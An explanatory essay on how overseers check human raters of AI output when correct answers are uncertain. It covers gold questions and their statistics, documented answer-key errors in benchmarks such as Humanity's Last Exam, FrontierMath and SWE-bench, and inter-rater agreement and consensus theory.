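# Checking human raters when nobody holds the right answers

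## What do gold questions check, and what must be true for them to work?

Companies that develop AI systems pay many people, called raters, to judge the systems' output. Raters pick the better of two chatbot answers, mark a solution as correct or incorrect, or score an essay against a rubric. Some are crowdworkers who take small jobs on open platforms, and others are specialists. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* describes the recruiting firm Mercor, which hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025 for projects at large AI companies and offers a dermatologist up to $250 an hour. The Swedish outlet Dagens PS reports in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* that Mercor's experts write clinical cases, legal questions and math problems hard enough to make a model answer wrongly, and then correct the answer.

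In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of outputs. Developers train a second model to predict the raters' preferences, then train the AI system to produce outputs that this second model scores highly. If raters consistently make the same mistake, training rewards it. Developers also use ratings to compare finished systems and to build test sets, where the raters' answers become the standard. Khan's *How Do You Grade the Graders?* describes a health hotline in Mozambique where three people transcribe and translate recorded calls and extract facts from them. If one of them mishears "measles" as "malaria", no later step catches the error, and the team trains and tests its models against it.

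The overseer, the person or organisation that checks the raters, cannot compare every judgment with the truth. As Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, an overseer who had the truth for every item would not need raters. Interviews and credentials help, but a candidate who interviews well and has strong credentials can still misjudge the actual items. Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, for example, describes the usual way into the better-paid work as a video assessment in which an AI avatar analyses the candidate's technical depth, cadence and enunciation. Overseers therefore commonly mix in a few gold questions, whose trusted answers they know and the rater does not, and score the rater on those.

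### How the check runs

Appen's *Quality Management*, a tutorial for the data-labelling company's customers, describes a typical procedure. The customer writes the gold questions and the answer key. To screen new raters, the platform gives them a quiz made up entirely of gold questions and admits only those who score at or above the customer's minimum. To monitor raters during the job, it puts one gold question in an unknown position on every page of five to ten items. It compares each gold answer with the key and updates the rater's score. If the score ever drops below the minimum, the platform removes the rater, throws out all their judgments and has better-scoring raters redo the work.

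Raters see each gold question only once, and a rater who has seen them all must stop. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 gold questions per job. If a job has 100, with ten in the quiz and one on each later page of ten items, a rater can finish 90 pages, or 810 real items, before the gold questions run out.

Khan's team runs a smaller version, with three gold recordings in each batch of 30. Doctors, administrators or the most senior annotator have already transcribed these three. Nobody may claim more than two batches a day, so an overseer waits at least four working days to see 20 gold results from one person.

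Twenty is a useful number for seeing how much such a test can tell. Suppose the pass mark is 16 out of 20, or 80%, the lower end of the 80 to 90% that Khan gives as typical in the industry. Write *p* for the rater's true accuracy, meaning the share of all their judgments that are true. If each gold question is an independent draw with that chance of success, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 16 to 20.

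A rater with a true accuracy of 60% passes the test about 5% of the time, one with 70% about 24% of the time, and one with 90% about 96% of the time. The test separates good raters from poor ones quite well, but some poor raters still pass. If 100 raters of each kind apply, about 125 pass, and 29 of those, nearly a quarter, have a true accuracy below the 80% that the pass mark seems to imply. A longer test lets fewer poor raters through. With a pass mark of 80 out of 100, fewer than 2% of the 70% raters pass, while more than 99% of the 90% raters do.

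Monitoring later catches many of the raters who passed the quiz by luck. If the quiz counts towards the running score, a rater who entered with exactly 16 right and misses the next gold question falls to 16 out of 21, or 76%, and is removed. The same rule also removes some good raters, since about 9% of those with a true accuracy of 90% score exactly 16 in the quiz.

The formula treats *p* as a fixed trait, but people respond to tests. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) model a rater who chooses how hard to work after learning how the bonus depends on the gold questions. A rater well above the pass mark can work less and still pass almost every time, so effort falls towards the level the mark requires as the number *n* of gold questions grows. For a rater with fixed accuracy, the randomness left in the pass-or-fail result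 shrinks exponentially with *n*. For a strategic rater whom the company wants to hold at a given level of effort, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 20 gold questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of less than three.

### Three conditions

This arithmetic covers only the gold questions. An overseer can use them to learn about the rest of the work only if the answer key is correct, the gold questions resemble the real work, and raters can't recognise them.

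Gold questions measure accuracy only if the answer key is right. Appen compares the rater's answer with the job owner's, so the "accuracy" it reports is the rate at which the rater matches the owner. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, a survey of the older literature by Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues (2018), even defines the quality of a task as the extent to which its output meets or exceeds the expectations of whoever ordered it. Matching the owner amounts to being right when the question is whether a tweet contains an airport code, which is the exercise in Appen's tutorial. But the owner can be wrong about whether a proof holds, and a rater who spots a flaw the owner missed is then marked wrong. Having experts write the key helps, though experts make mistakes too.

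Appen's advice shows how well gold questions suit easy work. Appen recommends gold questions that are hard enough to test a rater but easy enough for anyone who follows the instructions. If too many raters miss and contest them, Appen pauses the job and asks the customer to review the most disputed ones. This makes sense when following the instructions is enough to get the right answer, because a question that most people miss probably has a wrong answer key or confusing wording. When the work is hard, the same practice can remove questions that most raters get wrong even though the key is correct, which are the ones an overseer would most want to keep.

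The gold must also resemble the real work, since otherwise scores on it won't measure how well raters do that work. Two of the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed stressed this about their own gold labels, and the paper concludes that unrepresentative gold will systematically miss problems. Liu and colleagues want gold items to have answers that are certain and to follow the same distribution as the rest of the data. To find them, they select the items that a reward model (the kind of model RLHF uses to predict preferences) is most certain about. Those items are also likely to be the easiest, so this method gives up some resemblance to get reliable answers, though the loss is small when most items are clear.

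Finally, raters must not recognise the gold questions, or they will take care over those and put less effort into the rest. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, note that workers identify and flag gold questions when a small pool is used repeatedly. Appen offers a setting that never reveals that an item was a test, which stops raters from passing on the answers but also from learning from their errors. Openly marked gold with feedback can be good training. In a task of drawing boxes around faces in photographs, Hettiachchi and colleagues found that it was the only one of several standard methods that improved the work. An overseer who hides the gold to measure raters' work loses some of this training benefit.

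Liu and colleagues tested how much hiding gold questions matters. They asked 90 people to choose the safer of two chatbot responses for nine items, two of which were gold. For half the raters, the gold items looked like the others. For the other half, each gold item included a line that announced an attention check and gave the answer. With hidden gold, raters who got both gold items right scored 92.2% on the other seven, and raters who missed at least one scored 81.1%. With announced checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Hidden gold therefore separated more careful raters from less careful ones somewhat better than announced checks did. The experiment was small, with 45 people in each arm, and its conditions were favorable, because the researchers chose the other seven items from those where a reward model gave the recorded answer a probability above 90%. The result supports using gold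 to test attention on clear questions. It doesn't show whether gold can detect raters who are paying full attention but lack the knowledge or skill to judge the responses.

### The same result and the true result

In measurement theory, a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result is true. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* explains the difference with a bathroom scale. A scale that shows the same weight every time is reliable, even if it is always five pounds off, and its owner discovers the error only by using a better scale at the doctor's. Gold questions test validity in the same way, by comparing raters' answers with more accurate ones, so they work only if someone already has those more accurate answers.

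Without an answer key, an overseer can still compare raters with each other. The agreement rate is the share of a rater's judgments that match those of other raters. Chance-corrected agreement rescales this rate so that zero means the agreement expected by chance and one means perfect agreement. The best-known version, Cohen's kappa, is (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two people ignore the item and each roll a die, answering "yes" only on a six, they will agree 72% of the time, but their expected kappa is zero. Both figures measure reliability, so they can be high even when raters share a misunderstanding.

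### Too hard, in different ways

Everything above assumes that somebody can write the answer key. A task can be "too hard for the raters" in several ways, and the assumption holds better in some than in others. The hotline recordings, with some invented details, can illustrate them.

Callers to the hotline sometimes switch from Portuguese to Makhuwa in mid-sentence, and the transcriber may know too little Makhuwa to follow. A fluent speaker can write the phrase down after hearing it once. Similarly, a dermatologist can judge a skin lesion that a general rater can't. In cases like these, the obstacle to getting the right answer is mostly the money needed to pay an expert.

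Now suppose the line was so bad that even the fluent speaker needs two days to work out what the caller said, by filtering the audio and comparing it with the caller's other sentences. Much advanced work is like this, including long proofs that take a specialist weeks to verify. Experts can work out the answer to any single item, but they can't do a hundred of them in a week.

Finally, suppose static has wiped the word out. The caller said either "measles" or "malaria", and nobody will ever establish which. Harvey and colleagues use the term "impossibility" for items that do not contain enough information to determine the answer. The overseer is in the same position with an open conjecture in mathematics, but for a different reason. The conjecture is either true or false, but at present nobody can tell which.

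In each of these situations, there is a fact that a rater's judgment either matches or doesn't. Some questions have no single right answer, and people easily mistake them for hard ones. Khan's team ran into such a question in translation. One translator may write that a caller asked about the symptoms of malaria, and another that she wanted to know how to recognise the disease. Both versions are correct, though they share few words. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines the same problem in ratings of AI outputs. A comment may be toxic on one reasonable reading of the instructions and harmless on another. If raters must choose "yes" or "no", an even split could mean that half of them firmly see toxicity and half firmly do not, or that all of them find both answers defensible and pick at random, and the forced answers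 don't show which.

Reducing such a split to one gold answer can make a worse judge rank above a better one. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial language models as automatic judges across eleven rating tasks. The usual method scores judges against single forced answers. On toxicity, the judge that ranked first by this method was 30% less consistent with human decisions than the one that ranked second from last, once the researchers counted every answer that raters found reasonable. They suggest letting raters mark all the defensible answers, or adding a "maybe" option with a rule for using it. Appen likewise lets customers accept both "slightly positive" and "highly positive" for the same tweet.

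Raters may disagree either because the right answer is unknown or because there isn't one, and the two cases can look identical in the data. Overseers can tell them apart by asking whether more time, skill or evidence would settle the question. Those who don't ask this tend to blame the raters. Harvey and colleagues cite research on annotation managers who treated widespread disagreement as error and refused to pay large groups of people, when the tasks were probably at fault.

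Which condition fails depends on the kind of difficulty. When raters fail and experts succeed, all the conditions can still hold. Experts write the key, most raters fail the gold questions, and the overseer correctly learns that most raters can't answer them. When experts need days or weeks for each item, the key can still be right, but it will cover few questions. Reusing those questions lets raters recognise them, and adding quicker ones makes the set less like the real work. When nobody can tell which answer is right, the overseer can't get a correct key, and gold questions drawn from answerable ones differ from the real work in the respect being tested. When no single right answer exists, more expertise or money can't fix a one-answer key, so the overseer has to accept several answers or ask a different question.

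## Are the answer keys themselves right at the limit of expertise?

When most raters can't answer a gold question, the overseer often can't either, and has to trust a specialist's key. Companies keep their gold questions secret, so outsiders can't count the wrong keys. The nearest public evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with answer keys that developers use to score AI models. Specialists write the hardest benchmarks much as they would write hard gold questions, except that a model answers them instead of a rater. Since 2025, several groups have rechecked four of these benchmarks and found faults in a large share of each.

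### Humanity's Last Exam

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 academic questions. Contributors first tried each question on up to six leading models. A short-answer question went forward only if every model missed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. About 13,000 questions passed this test, from more than 70,000 attempts. The organisers and reviewers with graduate degrees in the field then chose the final set. Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions. The organisers did not expect reviewers to check every solution in full, and The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers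 are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, examined HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions in July 2025. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that it checked all 321, combining its own agent's findings with the judgment of independent specialists. FutureHouse concluded that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted the official answer to 29 ± 3.7% of the questions (95% confidence interval). In Ríos's rounded figures, the literature supported about half of the answers, and the remaining fifth depended on interpretation. One question asked which noble gas made up the smallest share of terrestrial matter in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an element of which scientists have made only a few atoms. FutureHouse objected that theory predicts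 oganesson is a solid, not a gas, and that papers from 2002 on the Earth's noble gases omit it. FutureHouse later published a vetted subset of 149 of the 321 questions.

HLE's organisers got lower figures from their own checks. Before release, they recruited students from top American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. When a student flagged an error, the organisers, the student and the question's author discussed it until they agreed. The organisers removed or revised questions with similar faults, then repeated the exercise on 200 new questions. Their final estimate of what they call the expert disagreement rate was 15.4% for the public set. After FutureHouse published its result, they rechecked a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a rate of about 18%.

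Much of the gap between 18% and 29% seems to come from the rule for counting errors. The organisers used several reviewers per question and let the question's author reply. If they had counted every question that a single reviewer objected to, their 18% would have become 25%. They defend their rule with cases in which one reviewer confirmed the answer using something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper. This is a fair point about obscure questions. But the rule also gives a say to the author, who gained co-authorship and perhaps a prize from the question, so it may let some bad keys through.

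In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and written solution, and several AI models attempted each question repeatedly. Specialists inside the company then made the final decisions, accepting 668 questions unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain.

Some revisions changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect scoring, so these counts don't mean that three-quarters of the keys were wrong. The team did not at first accept 1,832 of the questions. About half of the answers to these were valid, and the rest were either wrong or hard to verify. In mathematics and biology, the team could usually reach a verdict, and found more than a third of the answers wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, it marked about two-thirds to three-quarters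 of them as uncertain.

### Mathematics and software

Mathematical answer keys should be among the most reliable, since a correct proof leaves nothing to interpret. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The answer is usually a number or a formula that a program can check. At the original release, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems were fatally ambiguous or had a fault in the answer key or checking program.

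In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes the resulting update of 12 June, which addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems by correcting 135 and removing 12. The review covered the whole benchmark, so sampling can't explain the high figure. Epoch removed 7 of the 50 hardest problems, but only 5 of the other 300. The 42% includes errors in problem statements as well as in answers, so the share of wrong answers is probably lower.

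In software benchmarks, the answer key is a set of tests. SWE-bench gives a model the code of an open-source project and a description of a bug or missing feature, and runs hidden tests on the model's fix. In 2024, OpenAI had three expert engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the 500, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they flagged. The review found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

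The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests required details the task had never specified. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a programmer who fixes the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description had left out.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with. If the other 362 problems are all sound, about 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty. Even that is a lot, because three engineers had already checked each problem for exactly these faults.

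OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter searched all 731 public tasks and flagged 286, which were then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final judgment, identifying 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task, and their review identified 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI put the true figure at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any faults there remain uncounted. Some of the faults favored the model because the tests were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

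### Why hard keys collect errors

Checking a hard answer can take as long as finding it. In a few minutes, a reviewer can see whether a question is clear and whether its solution looks professional, but not whether a long derivation contains a mistake. For some questions, hardly anyone but the contributor knows enough to check the answer. HLE deliberately includes questions that draw on contributors' own laboratory work, which an outside reviewer may not find in any publication.

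Errors in the answer key are also harder to notice on hard questions once the questions are in use. Raters' complaints can expose a wrong key on an easy question, but people expect most raters to miss a hard one, so they have less reason to suspect the key.

Filtering for difficulty makes wrong keys much more common. Suppose specialists write 1,000 questions and get 5% of the keys wrong. A model's answer matches the key 80% of the time when the key is right and 2% of the time when it is wrong. The organisers keep only the questions where the model's answer doesn't match the key. They keep 190 of the 950 questions with right keys and 49 of the 50 with wrong keys. The final set has 239 questions, and about 20% of the keys are wrong, four times the original share.

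In general, if *w* is the original share of wrong keys, and *r* and *s* are the model's chances of matching a right key and a wrong one, then

share of wrong keys after filtering = w(1 − s) / [w(1 − s) + (1 − w)(1 − r)].

A better model leaves a larger share of wrong keys in the filtered set. If *r* rises from 80% to 95%, the share of wrong keys among the questions kept rises to about half, because the model removes nearly all the sound questions and leaves the faulty ones. With a weak model that matches only 20% of right keys, the share is about 6%, hardly more than before filtering. These inputs are invented, and HLE's real filter used several models and allowed contributors to try repeatedly. Repeated attempts probably add to the problem, because a contributor who keeps changing a question until every model misses it may stop at a version whose key is wrong.

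The same thing happens when an overseer keeps the gold questions that most raters miss, in order to challenge good raters. The overseer can't tell from the raters' scores alone which of those questions have wrong keys.

The revised HLE questions show how easily a wrong key can make a question look too hard for the models. When Zhai and colleagues compared models on text-only items whose question or answer they had changed, GPT-5.2 scored 14% on the original version and 52% on the revised one. Most of the other models gained between 30 and 40 percentage points. Some of this gain may come from how the team made the new keys, though, because they used models' attempts to find suspicious items and suggest repairs.

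### What a wrong key does to a rater's score

In the simplest case, the questions are yes/no and the errors in the key fall at random. If *a* is the rater's true accuracy and *e* is the share of wrong keys, the rater matches the key either by being right when the key is right or by being wrong when the key is wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If 20% of the keys are wrong, a rater whose true accuracy is 95% scores 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77%, and one whose true accuracy is 75% scores 65%. Both look worse than they are, and the gap between them shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12.

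On a 20-question test with a pass mark of 16, the better rater would pass almost every time if the key were right. With this key, about half of such raters fail, and the weaker rater's chance of passing falls from about 41% to 12%. The two kinds of rater are now harder to tell apart at any pass mark, so lowering it would not fully fix the test. To separate them as reliably as before, the overseer needs about five times as many gold questions. At the limit of expertise, extra questions are expensive, and the keyed answer to each one may also be wrong.

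If the errors really are random and the overseer knows how common they are, the formula can be turned around to recover the true accuracy:

a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e).

A measured 77% then becomes 95% again. So random errors in the key waste money and cause good raters to be rejected, but the better rater still scores higher over a long enough test.

The outcome is much worse if the errors come from a misconception that the key writer shares with some raters. Suppose two raters are each right on 95% of ordinary questions, but a fifth of the gold questions involve a point that the key writer has misunderstood. The first rater understands the point and is right on 95% of those questions too, while the second shares the misconception and gets them all wrong.

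| Rater | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the point | 95% | 77% |
| Shares the key writer's misconception | 76% | 96% |

The overseer now prefers the wrong rater, and a longer test only makes the overseer more confident in that choice. The correction for random errors doesn't help either. It turns the second rater's 96% into an impossible 127%, which would warn an overseer who knew that a fifth of the keys were wrong, but that overseer would probably have fixed them already. A key based on agreement among several experts can have the same defect if they all learned the same mistake.

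FutureHouse found a possible real case in HLE. A question asks how long a pharmacist may use a single-dose ampoule after opening it in a sterile environment, and the key is one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the official American standard as applying that limit to vials and requiring ampoules to be used immediately. They traced the likely confusion to a slide from a pharmacy regulator's meeting, which AI research tools also find and repeat. If they are right, a rater would score better on this question by relying on the slide than by reading the standard carefully.

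Knowing the key writer's habits can have a similar effect. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description never clearly asked for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. An equally skilled programmer who hadn't seen the notes would probably have failed.

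### What the repairs rest on

Audits can help correct faulty answer keys. Each of the audits above found real errors, and both FrontierMath and HLE now have corrected versions. An overseer with a few hundred gold questions could pay for similar work, starting with the questions that strong raters keep getting wrong, much as OpenAI started with those that o3 kept failing. This is worth the money because a faulty question that tests dozens of raters does more damage than a faulty judgment by one of them.

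How far auditors can repair answer keys depends on how they know that a key is wrong. Some faults are obvious once somebody points them out. Anyone can read the SWE-bench description and see that it never mentions "get_annotation". A mathematician who finds a false step in a solution can show it to its author, who will normally concede. In these cases, the auditor doesn't need to be a better expert than the key writer, because both can inspect the evidence.

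Showing that an answer key is right is much harder than showing that it is wrong. An auditor who looks for an error and finds none may have missed one, as the first reviewers of SWE-bench Verified did. Getting the same answer independently is better evidence, but how much better depends on the kind of question. Two people who separately derive the same 12-digit number are almost certainly both right, unless they made the same mistake in setting up the problem, whereas two who both answer "yes" may share a misconception. The errors an audit finds therefore deserve more confidence than the keys it passes.

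When an answer depends on specialised knowledge, auditors who can't find support for it must also decide what that means. One HLE question asks what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded eating. The key is nectar, and the question's author says that several papers report it. FutureHouse searched and found reports of snakeflies eating aphids and occasionally pollen, but no reports of them eating nectar. This makes the key doubtful but doesn't refute it, because the missing paper could be the kind of obscure source that HLE's organisers say their reviewers sometimes found.

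In other cases, whether the auditor's correction is right depends on how one reads the question. Zhai and colleagues describe a question about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. The question is how often the second model accepts if both are the same model. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because the two run slightly different calculations on the hardware and so get slightly different probabilities. The revised answer is exactly 100%, which follows from the formula and is correct for the algorithm, but the original describes something that happens on real machines. A rater with practical experience could reasonably give the original answer and would now lose the point.

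Using models to audit answer keys brings back the problem of shared misconceptions. Zhai and colleagues looked for questions on which the models and the key strongly disagreed, which is an efficient way to find a wrong key if the models are more accurate than its writer. But if the models learned the same mistake as the writer, their answers will match the wrong key and the question will attract less suspicion. This is one reason an AI auditor's approval isn't enough to show that a key is right.

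Zhai and colleagues left 689 questions as uncertain. A different specialist might settle some of them, and the team labels each with the expertise it needs. Others are uncertain because experts disagree. An overseer who still wants an answer key for those can hire more experts, but the key will then record only which answer most of them preferred.

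## What does agreement between raters show once there is no answer key?

When the answer key contains only the answers most experts prefer, a rater's score measures agreement with those experts, even if the platform reports it as accuracy.

### How a check of accuracy becomes a check of agreement

Suppose a dermatologist judges from photographs whether moles are melanomas, the most dangerous kind of skin cancer. If surgeons removed the moles and a laboratory examined the tissue, the overseer has an answer key based on better evidence than the photographs. The overseer can then mark the dermatologist's mistake wrong even if every colleague made the same one.

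Now suppose there is no tissue to examine, so the overseer asks five senior dermatologists to judge the photographs and uses the majority answer. This corrects many individual mistakes: if each member is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. But a rater who makes the same mistake as most of the panel is now marked correct.

A panel can also contradict itself. *Repeatability of radiographic assessments for feline hip dysplasia* compared the consensus grades that expert readers gave the same X-rays of cats' hips on two separate occasions. The consensus grade changed up to 30% of the time, depending on the first grade and on whether the rule was a majority or unanimity. Whenever it changed, at least one of the two grades was wrong, so consensus does not guarantee a correct diagnosis.

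Some panels discuss their disagreements, which can raise their agreement scores considerably. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) describes work by Nahum and colleagues in which two experts separately judged whether texts were factually consistent, then discussed the cases where they differed. Their chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.486 to 0.851. The labels may well have improved, since one expert can point out a sentence that the other overlooked. But the rise in agreement is poor evidence of this, because two people who discuss their differences to reach a consensus will agree more often afterwards, even if one of them only gave in to the more stubborn person.

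Agreement is better evidence when raters reach it independently. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions published in 2023, Rein and colleagues had other specialists in the field answer each question before seeing the writer's answer. They treated a match as a sign that the question had an objective answer. This check can expose a badly worded question or a mistake by its writer, but not a mistake that the whole field shares.

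Panels are expensive, so many overseers check raters against their own answers or those of a single reviewer. OpenAI did this in 2022 when it chose raters for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the researchers first flagged sensitive texts and ranked model outputs themselves. Candidates then did the same tasks, and the researchers looked for at least 75% agreement with their own labels on each. The researchers also scored candidates' written replies to sensitive prompts out of seven and looked for an average of at least six. These were soft cutoffs, and the final choice was subjective.

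Measuring agreement with the researchers made sense for much of that job, because OpenAI wanted raters who would apply its standards, and no outside fact determines which of two advertisements is better. But the raters also had to judge whether outputs were truthful, and a researcher can be wrong about that. The researchers also changed their standards during the project. They told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but below them in the final evaluation. A rater could therefore rank the same two outputs in opposite orders at the two stages and agree with the researchers both times.

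When there is only one reviewer, no one can outvote their mistakes. In the dermatology example, replacing the panel with one of its members lowers the key's accuracy from 94% to 80%. A rater's score also doesn't show whether a judgment was wrong or the reviewer just disliked it.

Scale AI combines several of these checks for its PhD-level problems. One expert solves the problem, and a second solves it without seeing the first answer. If their answers differ, they discuss the problem until they agree, and another person then makes a final check. Scale says that one person often can't solve these problems alone, which is a good reason to use several. But the final check is still a person's judgment, and Scale used it to label contributors' answers correct or incorrect when it built a test set from more than 500 such problems. Before Scale added an automated checker, the final reviewers flagged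 9% of the items that reached them, so they did find faults that the earlier stages had missed. The 9% can't include mistakes that the final reviewers also made.

The cheapest option is to compare raters with each other, without a reviewer. Seven of the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed calculated agreement between raters, while only four compared raters with gold labels. Several said that high agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels, but they pursued it anyway because outsiders expect it. Pursuing agreement can change what the labels measure. One researcher's project marked gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, where it was hard to decide whether an exchange full of interruptions contained one sexual reference to a woman or three. To raise agreement, the team labeled longer stretches of text. Several references could then be recorded as one, although the researcher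 believed that the repetition mattered.

Without an answer key, an agreement score can miss any mistake the raters share, including a misreading of the instructions. Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza (2020), in *As if sand were stone*, measured the effect with 13 radiologists who looked for torn ligaments and menisci in 417 knee scans. On average, the radiologists matched the dataset's reference labels 81% of the time and the majority of their colleagues 87% of the time. The researchers' significance test did not confirm the difference, although their confidence intervals for the two figures don't overlap.

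### When agreement rises with accuracy

Even without an answer key, agreement between raters can be a good guide to who is accurate. *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) shows when this is true for questions with two possible answers.

Suppose a rater has accuracy *p*, and the other raters form a large pool with mean accuracy *m*. On a yes/no question, the rater and a colleague agree if they are both right or both wrong. If one person's errors are independent of another's, the chance of both being right is *pm* and the chance of both being wrong is (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*). So

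expected agreement = pm + (1 − p)(1 − m) = (1 − m) + p(2m − 1).

Each extra point of a rater's accuracy changes their expected agreement with the others by 2*m* − 1 points, where *m* is the other raters' accuracy. Better raters therefore agree more only if *m* is above 0.5. With *m* = 0.7, a rater who is right 90% of the time agrees with the others 66% of the time, and one who is right 60% of the time agrees 54% of the time. With *m* = 0.35, the better rater agrees 38% of the time and the worse one 47%. If *m* is exactly 0.5, every rater's expected agreement is 50%, regardless of skill.

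In a small team, each rater makes up a noticeable part of the pool that the others face. For raters *i* and *j* in a team of *N*, Kurvers and colleagues show that

agreement of j − agreement of i = (pⱼ − pᵢ) · (N − 2)/(N − 1) · (2m* − 1),

where *m*\* is the mean accuracy of everyone except these two. Their agreement with each other counts equally for both, so it cancels out. In a team of three, the fraction is one half. If the third member is right 70% of the time, the gap between the 90% rater and the 60% rater shrinks from 12 percentage points to 6. If the third member is right less than half the time, the worse rater comes out ahead.

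The derivation uses expected values, as if each rater had judged a very large number of items, and it assumes independent errors. Kurvers and colleagues tested how much these assumptions matter by simulating groups of ten raters who made 10, 25 or 100 decisions, with different degrees of correlation between raters. When average accuracy was above 50%, agreement and accuracy rose together except in the extreme case of few decisions and maximum correlation.

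They then tested the idea on four existing datasets in which the truth came from outside the group of raters. For mammograms, it was whether the woman received a cancer diagnosis within the next year or stayed free of cancer for two years. The truth came from tissue samples for skin lesions, later events for forecasts, and census figures for city sizes. The table gives the rank correlation between people's agreement with the others and their accuracy. A value of 1 means that both measures rank people in the same order, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

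| Task | Raters | Items | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer in mammograms | 101 | 155 | 0.56 |
| Melanoma in images of skin | 40 | 108 | 0.83 |
| Geopolitical forecasts | 90 | 94 | 0.84 |
| Which of two cities is larger | 99 | 1,000 | 0.84 |

The researchers picked people by their agreement on some items, without using an answer key, and then tested them on others. They needed only 20 to 30 decisions to identify good performers reliably, about as many as in a short gold test. The method worked because accurate people made similar decisions, while inaccurate people made different mistakes from one another.

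But average accuracy in all four datasets was well above chance. Kurvers and colleagues think it reasonable to expect above-chance accuracy in many, if not most, yes/no problems. The assumption is much riskier for problems chosen because people or models get them wrong, as the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam did with models. The overseer can't check the assumption by looking at agreement, because two raters who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of items, and so do two who are each right 30% of the time.

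### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Consensus theory, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced in anthropology in 1986, uses agreement between raters to estimate how accurate each rater is. It then gives the better raters more weight in working out the answers.

Three raters and a set of yes/no questions are enough to show the principle. Let *d* = 2*p* − 1, so that *d* is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for a rater who is always right. If errors are independent, the agreement formula for any two raters becomes

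2 × (agreement between i and j) − 1 = dᵢ · dⱼ.

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74% of the questions, Ana and Carla on 58%, and Ben and Carla on 56%. The left side of the equation is then 0.48 for Ana and Ben, 0.16 for Ana and Carla, and 0.12 for Ben and Carla. Multiplying the two numbers that involve Ana and dividing by the one that doesn't gives

d² for Ana = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64.

So Ana's *d* is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 60% for Carla, and none of these estimates requires knowing the right answers.

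The calculation has a second solution, because the square of −0.8 is also 0.64. If Ana's *d* is −0.8, she is right only 10% of the time, Ben 20% and Carla 40%, and the agreement rates would be exactly the same. An overseer who rejects this solution is assuming that the raters are mostly right, and other statistical models that infer skill from labels alone need a similar assumption about the majority.

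In medicine the assumption is often safe. Weller and Mann (1997), in *Assessing Rater Performance without a "Gold Standard" Using Consensus Theory*, applied the method to people reading elbow X-rays and compared its estimates with follow-up data. They also ran it on 1,200 simulated datasets, some of which broke its assumption that a rater is equally good at recognising positive and negative cases. When the raters were highly competent, the method accurately estimated both their skill and the correct diagnoses, even if they favoured one answer. It is therefore useful for finding the weaker members of a competent group, but much less useful when the task is too hard for most of the group.

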